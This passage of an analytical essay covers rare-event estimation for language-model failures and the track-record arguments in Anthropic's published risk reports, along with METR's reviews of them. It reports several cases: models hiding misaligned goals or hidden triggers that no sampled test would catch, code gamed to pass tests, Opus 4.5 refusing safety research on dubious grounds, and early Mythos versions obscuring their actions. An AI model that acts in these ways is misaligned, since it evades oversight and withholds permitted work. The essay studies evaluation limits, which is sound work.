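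*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) alters the model's weights instead of its activity, and estimates events as rare as one in a billion. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens and rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used to train the altered model. The paper tests the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates on larger models would have taken too much computation.

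An estimate of this kind can be badly wrong without looking wrong. Suppose a model deletes a database once in a million tasks. In a tenth of these cases it types an obvious command, and in the rest it runs a faulty clean-up script. If the altered model types the command half the time but runs the script only once in a million tasks, 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain about 500 commands and no scripts. The estimate will be one in ten million, ten times too low. Repeating the experiment will usually give nearly the same answer, so the estimate will seem reliable.

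The estimate would still be correct on average over endless repetitions, but only because about one experiment in 1,000 would include the script and give an estimate hundreds of times too high. Yang and colleagues use the weights they observe to keep the altered model from concentrating on a few kinds of failure, but warn that these weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample partial replies from the unaltered model and periodically shift their effort towards those that seem most likely to end in failure. They use the model's internal activity to choose these replies, so the method's efficiency depends on whether a failure shows early signs.

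Other methods search over prompts instead of replies. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varies the details of school mathematics problems, learns which versions a model tends to get wrong, and samples those more heavily. It measured error rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 to within about 1% of their value. But the method depends on failures following a pattern that the search can learn. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that searches over prompts for the rarest outputs often find none that triggers them, so the estimate falls to zero. A reader could easily mistake that zero for evidence that the model never fails.

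In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour without access to a model's weights. They generate artificial prompts by a fixed mathematical rule, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, and search near them for more extreme ones. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write excessively long replies. But users don't send such prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how common a behaviour is in deployment.

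### What a formal bound guarantees

An importance sampling estimate may be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the true probability of harm for one fixed prompt.

The algorithm treats the possible replies as a tree, with a branch for each possible next token. The probability of any beginning of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its branches. If a beginning is harmful and nothing the model writes afterwards can undo the harm, every reply that starts this way is harmful. The algorithm follows the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful beginnings it finds. This total cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful reply, because any branch the algorithm has missed could only add to it.

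A case for safety instead needs a guaranteed maximum for the probability of harm. Nazeri and colleagues still calculate this using ordinary sampling and the exact version of the zero-failure bound. In one experiment on Phi-4, the guaranteed minimum was about 3 in 100 trillion, while the 95% confidence interval from sampling reached 28%. This upper limit was high because the researchers allowed only 1,000 tokens for each setting, enough for about a dozen replies. More samples would lower it, but only at the usual rate of about $3/n$.

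It is hard to do better using the tree. To prove that harm is rarer than one in a million, the algorithm would have to find harmless replies whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9999%. This is usually infeasible because even a short answer can take so many forms.

The minimum can still refute a claim that a model never gives a given kind of answer to a given prompt. Nazeri and colleagues say that the harmful replies they found show the model cannot be certified as safe. This is a demanding standard when the minimum is 3 in 100 trillion, since a model that failed exactly that often would be practically perfect for most purposes. However, the true rate could be far higher, and the minimum does not show how much higher.

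The guarantee also covers only what the researchers defined as harmful. In three of their four experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms, so a warning that mentioned a term counted and instructions that avoided all three did not. The experiments used small open models and replies of at most 128 tokens, and each took about an hour on one high-end processor. The method applies to single prompts, and the researchers leave extending it to a distribution of prompts for future work.

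### Conditions outside the sample

The methods differ most in where their prompts come from, and this determines what each can add to a clean record:

| Method | What it assumes about situations | What it adds to a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from elicitation probabilities | Future queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and its tail continues smoothly | A forecast for up to about 1,000 times as many queries |
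| Deployment simulation | People will use the new model much as they used the old one | The new model's failure rates before release, down to about 1 in 200,000 messages |
| Importance sampling of replies | Each estimate holds for one chosen prompt | The probability of failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests |
| Search over artificial prompts | The prompts follow a stated rule, which need not resemble real use | A comparison of how often different models show the same extreme behaviour |
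| Formal lower bound | The bound holds for one chosen prompt | Proof that the failure rate on that prompt is above zero |

All of these methods would miss a hidden trigger that appears in none of the sampled prompts. Apart from chance variation, they would give the same forecasts, simulated replies, estimates and bounds for a model with such a trigger as for a model without one.

Situations that nobody sampled can account for most of the total risk even if they are very rare. Suppose importance sampling shows that the failure rate in the sampled situations is one in a billion, but one use in a million falls outside them. If the model always fails in those uses, the overall failure rate is about one in a million, which is 1,000 times higher. Making the first estimate more precise would not account for these failures.

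The methods are much more useful once somebody has identified a dangerous condition. A developer worried about agents with broad access and no supervision could write prompts that create this situation and use importance sampling to estimate how often the model would misbehave in it. For simulations, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest oversampling conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for the bias. They add that even this would be insufficient if a new model's tools create dangers that the old conversations do not reveal.

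## Track-record arguments in published risk reports

In its public reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic cites its models' clean record without calculating a failure rate from it. Most of that record belongs to earlier models, because a company usually assesses a new model before people have used it much. Even Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4, with its main draft completed in August 2025, left out most of the evidence from that model's own public use.

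### The argument for Claude Opus 4.6

People had used Anthropic's earlier frontier models, including Opus 4.5, widely and sometimes for relatively high-stakes work. Anthropic argues that it would probably have seen warning signs if any of those models had been pursuing a coherent misaligned goal, and it saw none. It infers that its usual development process tends to produce models without such goals, at least when they are broadly similar to the earlier ones. Because Opus 4.6 resembles Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities, Anthropic considers it very unlikely to have a dangerous coherent goal.

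Anthropic says nobody can use this argument to claim in advance that all its future models will be safe. The argument requires experience with a released model that had similar training and was not dramatically less capable than the new one. The released model must also have shown no significant warning signs, despite good visibility into its use and an active search by researchers inside and outside the company. Even if two models are almost identical in design, someone could change how the new one behaves by tampering with its training data.

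The condition about warning signs is easy to get wrong because someone has to notice the signs. The break-in that came to light in August 2026 happened the month before Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report in February, and Anthropic later identified the model responsible as an early version of Opus 4.6. The break-in is weak evidence of a coherent misaligned goal, but Anthropic could not consider it in February because nobody there knew about it.

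In an appendix, Anthropic makes a different and in some ways better argument from the record. It compares how earlier models behaved in internal tests, internal use, ordinary public use and high-stakes public use, and finds no major differences that matter for safety. For example, both before and after release, Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that behave well only in tests, at least some of them should have behaved worse after release. This comparison uses faults that did occur, so it avoids the difficulty of learning from zero failures. The closest thing to a counterexample that Anthropic knew of was that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic missed this in its own tests, but the UK AI Security Institute found it before release.

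Neither argument rules out a misaligned model that never risks discovery. Anthropic concedes that a misaligned model might do nothing noticeable for many months after release, and that its good behaviour in high-stakes use "would not be sufficient evidence of alignment". The company thinks such successful concealment is very unlikely at current levels of ability, because it would expect to see some failed attempts first. It is also somewhat reassured by limited research into recent models' internal workings.

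### Less weight in April, a higher rating in August

The condition about capability was harder to meet for Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic wrote that this model's lead in capability over Opus 4.6 was larger than the gap between previous releases, so it gave the argument less weight. It still considered the record some evidence, because it thought the aspects of development most relevant to alignment were similar enough across the models. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", compared with "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6 in February.

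The premise of the argument also changed. In February it was mainly that people had used the earlier models very widely, and in April it was that those models could not reliably hide a misaligned goal over so much use. The new premise makes the argument clearer, but it also means the argument weakens as models get better at concealment. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful goal. If such a model would have a 5% chance of hiding the goal throughout its use, a very long clean record lowers the 10% to about 0.6%. If its chance of hiding the goal would be 40%, the same record lowers the 10% only to about 4%.

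There was some evidence that older models were bad at concealment. When testers tried to make Opus 4.5 scheme, it was bad at doing so subtly. But Anthropic also reported that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing.

The August *Risk Report* states the argument more cautiously. It says Anthropic's experience with earlier models suggests that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is "unlikely" in the new ones. It calls such misalignment "very unlikely" only after adding evidence from Anthropic's alignment tests, its training process and its attempts to create misaligned models on purpose.

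As thezvi paraphrases Anthropic's definitions, pervasive misalignment occurs over a broad range of inputs, so the company would expect to see it during training or testing. If the conditions are narrow enough that Anthropic could plausibly miss them, it calls the misalignment context-dependent. The claim about pervasive misalignment is therefore partly true by definition, because misalignment that is easy to miss counts as context-dependent instead. Thezvi objects that the relevant context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model could misbehave in almost all real use and still count as context-dependent. He still agrees that people would probably know about pervasive misalignment if it existed.

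Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its detailed claims still supported "very low" for the main categories of risk, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. He also points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the overall rating could hardly be lower. The new rating therefore does not measure how much the incidents weakened the argument from earlier models.

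### What METR accepted and what it disputed

METR has accepted Anthropic's conclusions about overall risk more readily than some of the claims behind them. In its 2025 review of the pilot report, METR accepted experience with earlier models as one reason to think the risk was low, though it had doubts about Anthropic's claims on deliberate underperformance and hidden cheating.

METR (2026) then reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, one from 11 February and a revised one it received on 3 March. Besides the evidence Anthropic shared, METR used its own measurements of Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, which it had made for other purposes but which informed its impression of how inclined recent Claude models are to cheat. METR was therefore also using earlier models as evidence about a new one. However, it had run these tests itself and could look for cheating directly, whereas a clean deployment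 record depends on other people noticing and reporting incidents.

The review of the August report's misalignment section had a much narrower basis. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers with this access can judge whether a report's conclusions follow from its evidence, but they cannot check whether the developer has missed any incidents. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's response to the August report as questioning its methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

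Anthropic provided extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement about capability also affects the argument from earlier models. That argument requires the new model not to be dramatically more capable than the old one, so a developer that underestimates the new model's abilities will give the old record too much weight.

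METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of misalignment risks from the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It covered the same month at all four companies, which should make them easier to compare. OpenAI's deployment simulation also draws on past use but does not require the old model to have behaved well.

### The standard for "proven in use"

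Under IEC 61508, engineers who want to reuse an existing component in a safety-related system can argue that it is proven in use. They need a record of the same version operating under the same or very similar conditions, including every failure and a documented count of uses. These requirements make the zero-failure bound meaningful. For example, the bound is $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of uses, so it can't be calculated without the count.

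| Requirement | Opus 4.6 report | Mythos Preview report |
|---|---|---|
| Same version | No, the record is from Opus 4.5 and earlier models | No, the record is from Opus 4.6 and earlier models |
| Same conditions of use | Partly, since Anthropic had used both models widely for coding | Less so, since Anthropic uses the new model more autonomously than any before it |
| Every failure recorded | No | No |
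| Documented count of use | None in the public argument | None in the public argument |

Neither report fully meets any of the four requirements. Anthropic again draws on earlier models in the August report, so its argument there does not meet the version requirement either.

The version requirement matters because, as Anthropic notes in the Opus 4.6 report, even small amounts of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can significantly change how well aligned a model is. Anthropic therefore expects nearly every new model to need a fresh alignment audit. The exception is a very small patch that uses less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation and that Anthropic has good reason to think will not change the relevant behaviour.

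The record of failures was also far from complete. When Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report, an automated supervisor covered more than 90% of its employees and ran on at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code made for them. The supervisor also reviewed earlier actions in each task, so it checked more than 10% of the total. For use that it does not monitor, Anthropic expects the people affected to report "a significant fraction" of highly consequential incidents, which is well short of all of them.

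Anthropic gives rough indicators of how many researchers study Claude, rather than a count of uses. More than 1,000 publications cited its paper on Constitutional AI, one of its main training methods, in 2025, and over 900 posts in a year on the forum LessWrong mentioned Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that both figures overstate how much of this work looks for misalignment. It estimates that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are looking for serious misalignment at any given time. That is a substantial search, but it doesn't show how often the models had an opportunity to do serious harm.

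A clean record can still be some evidence about a line of AI models, even if it would not qualify a valve controller for reuse. Proven-in-use claims support a numerical reliability level for one component, whereas Anthropic makes no numerical claim and says that its argument is not sufficient alone.

### A full calculation

Suppose a developer did try to calculate a bound from its record. Its model has held a billion conversations without any recorded sabotage. One in a million was high-stakes, so there were 1,000 of these. The developer examined 10% of them, or 100, and would have recognised half of any incidents, so those 100 are equivalent to 50 fully observed conversations. Many of them came from the same customers, which gives a design effect of 2 and leaves 25 effective trials. If $D$ is the design effect, the whole calculation is

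$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n\,w\,c\,s}{D} = \frac{10^9 \times 10^{-6} \times 0.1 \times 0.5}{2} = 25.$$

The exact 95% ceiling on the rate of sabotage in high-stakes conversations is $1-0.05^{1/25}$, or about 11%. The next billion conversations should include another 1,000 high-stakes ones, which at the ceiling rate would produce about 110 acts of sabotage. Applying the rule of three to a billion clean conversations would have given an upper limit of three.

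Twenty-five trials also do little to change an observer's beliefs. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model commits sabotage in one out of every 100 high-stakes conversations, and a 90% chance that it never does. A model with a 1-in-100 sabotage rate would have about a 78% chance of producing this clean record, so the observer should lower the 10% only to about 8%.

The ceiling changes like this when one factor changes and the others stay the same:

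| Factor | Starting value | Ten times worse | Ceiling | Improved value | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 100 million | 70% | 10 billion | 1.2% |
| High-stakes share | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.2% |
| Share examined | 10% | 1% | 70% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Share of incidents recognised | 50% | 5% | 70% | 100% | 5.8% |
| Design effect | 2 | 20 | 70% | 1 | 5.8% |

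If the record belongs to an earlier model, the developer also has to decide how much weight to give that record. At half weight, the 25 trials count as 12.5 and the ceiling rises to 21%.

The factors multiply, so making any one of them ten times worse has the same effect. The most important factor is therefore the one the developer is most likely to get badly wrong. That is probably the high-stakes share, because a developer can look up how many conversations it examined but rarely knows how many were high-stakes. A developer can also easily overestimate the share of incidents it recognises when the danger is subtle sabotage.

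Knowing which conversations were high-stakes would also greatly reduce the work of monitoring. A random 10% of all use is 100 million conversations, of which about 100 are high-stakes. If the developer could pick out the high-stakes conversations, it could examine all 1,000 of them instead.

The benefit might be smaller than the table suggests, though, because examining more conversations from the same customers also raises the design effect. Suppose the 100 examined conversations came from 20 customers, five from each, with a correlation of 0.25 between conversations with the same customer, which gives the design effect of 2. If the developer examined all 1,000 conversations, 50 from each customer, the design effect would rise to 13.25. Effective trials would increase only from 25 to about 38, and the ceiling would fall to 7.6% instead of 1.2%. More use by the same 20 customers could never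 bring the ceiling below about 7%, so the developer would learn more from new customers with different set-ups.

### Why the reports use words instead of numbers

A developer has little to gain from publishing an 11% ceiling on sabotage, and it may not have the counts to calculate one. A better reason to argue without a number is that the calculation uses only the high-stakes conversations, whereas Anthropic argues from the whole record, on the premise that a coherent misaligned goal would also show in ordinary use.

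If that premise is right, it matters more than any factor in the table. Suppose the model misbehaves at most 1,000 times as often in high-stakes conversations as in ordinary ones. With the same coverage, sensitivity and design effect, the billion conversations count as 25 million effective trials, and the ceiling on the rate of sabotage in high-stakes conversations is about 1 in 8,300. This is more than 900 times lower than 11%, but the developer has to support the assumed limit of 1,000 with other evidence. A verbal argument can include such evidence, for example that Opus 4.5 was clumsy when testers tried to make it scheme, without converting it into a number of clean conversations.

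Verbal arguments make it easy to count the same evidence more than once. Anthropic treats Opus 4.5's good behaviour as evidence about what Opus 4.6 will be like, and as evidence that tests before release predict behaviour afterwards. It also cites that behaviour as a reason to trust Opus 4.5 to grade Opus 4.6's tests, although it says this trust comes mainly from dozens of hours of human review. If Opus 4.5 had been hiding a misaligned goal, all three arguments could fail together. Suppose the chance of them failing together was 5%. A reader who assumed that the arguments fail independently, each with a 5% chance, would put the chance of all three failing at 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 20.

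Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic's August method divides the risk into categories and treats each as the product of the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would be expected to do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The structure is sensible, but Anthropic describes the factors with words such as "low" and "somewhat likely", which nobody can multiply. Readers also can't tell whether a change from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

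Developers can make a qualitative argument easier to check by stating in advance what would undermine it. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic lists developments that would cast doubt on applying its reasoning to later models. One is a new model trained with at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the previous one. Another is a high-risk use in which fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see what the model is doing. The list also includes a single incident in which a model that had already gone through an alignment audit attempts an unexpected and "egregiously misaligned" action that could substantially raise the risk. These conditions are much more specific than a phrase like "very low", although people could still disagree about whether a particular action was egregious.
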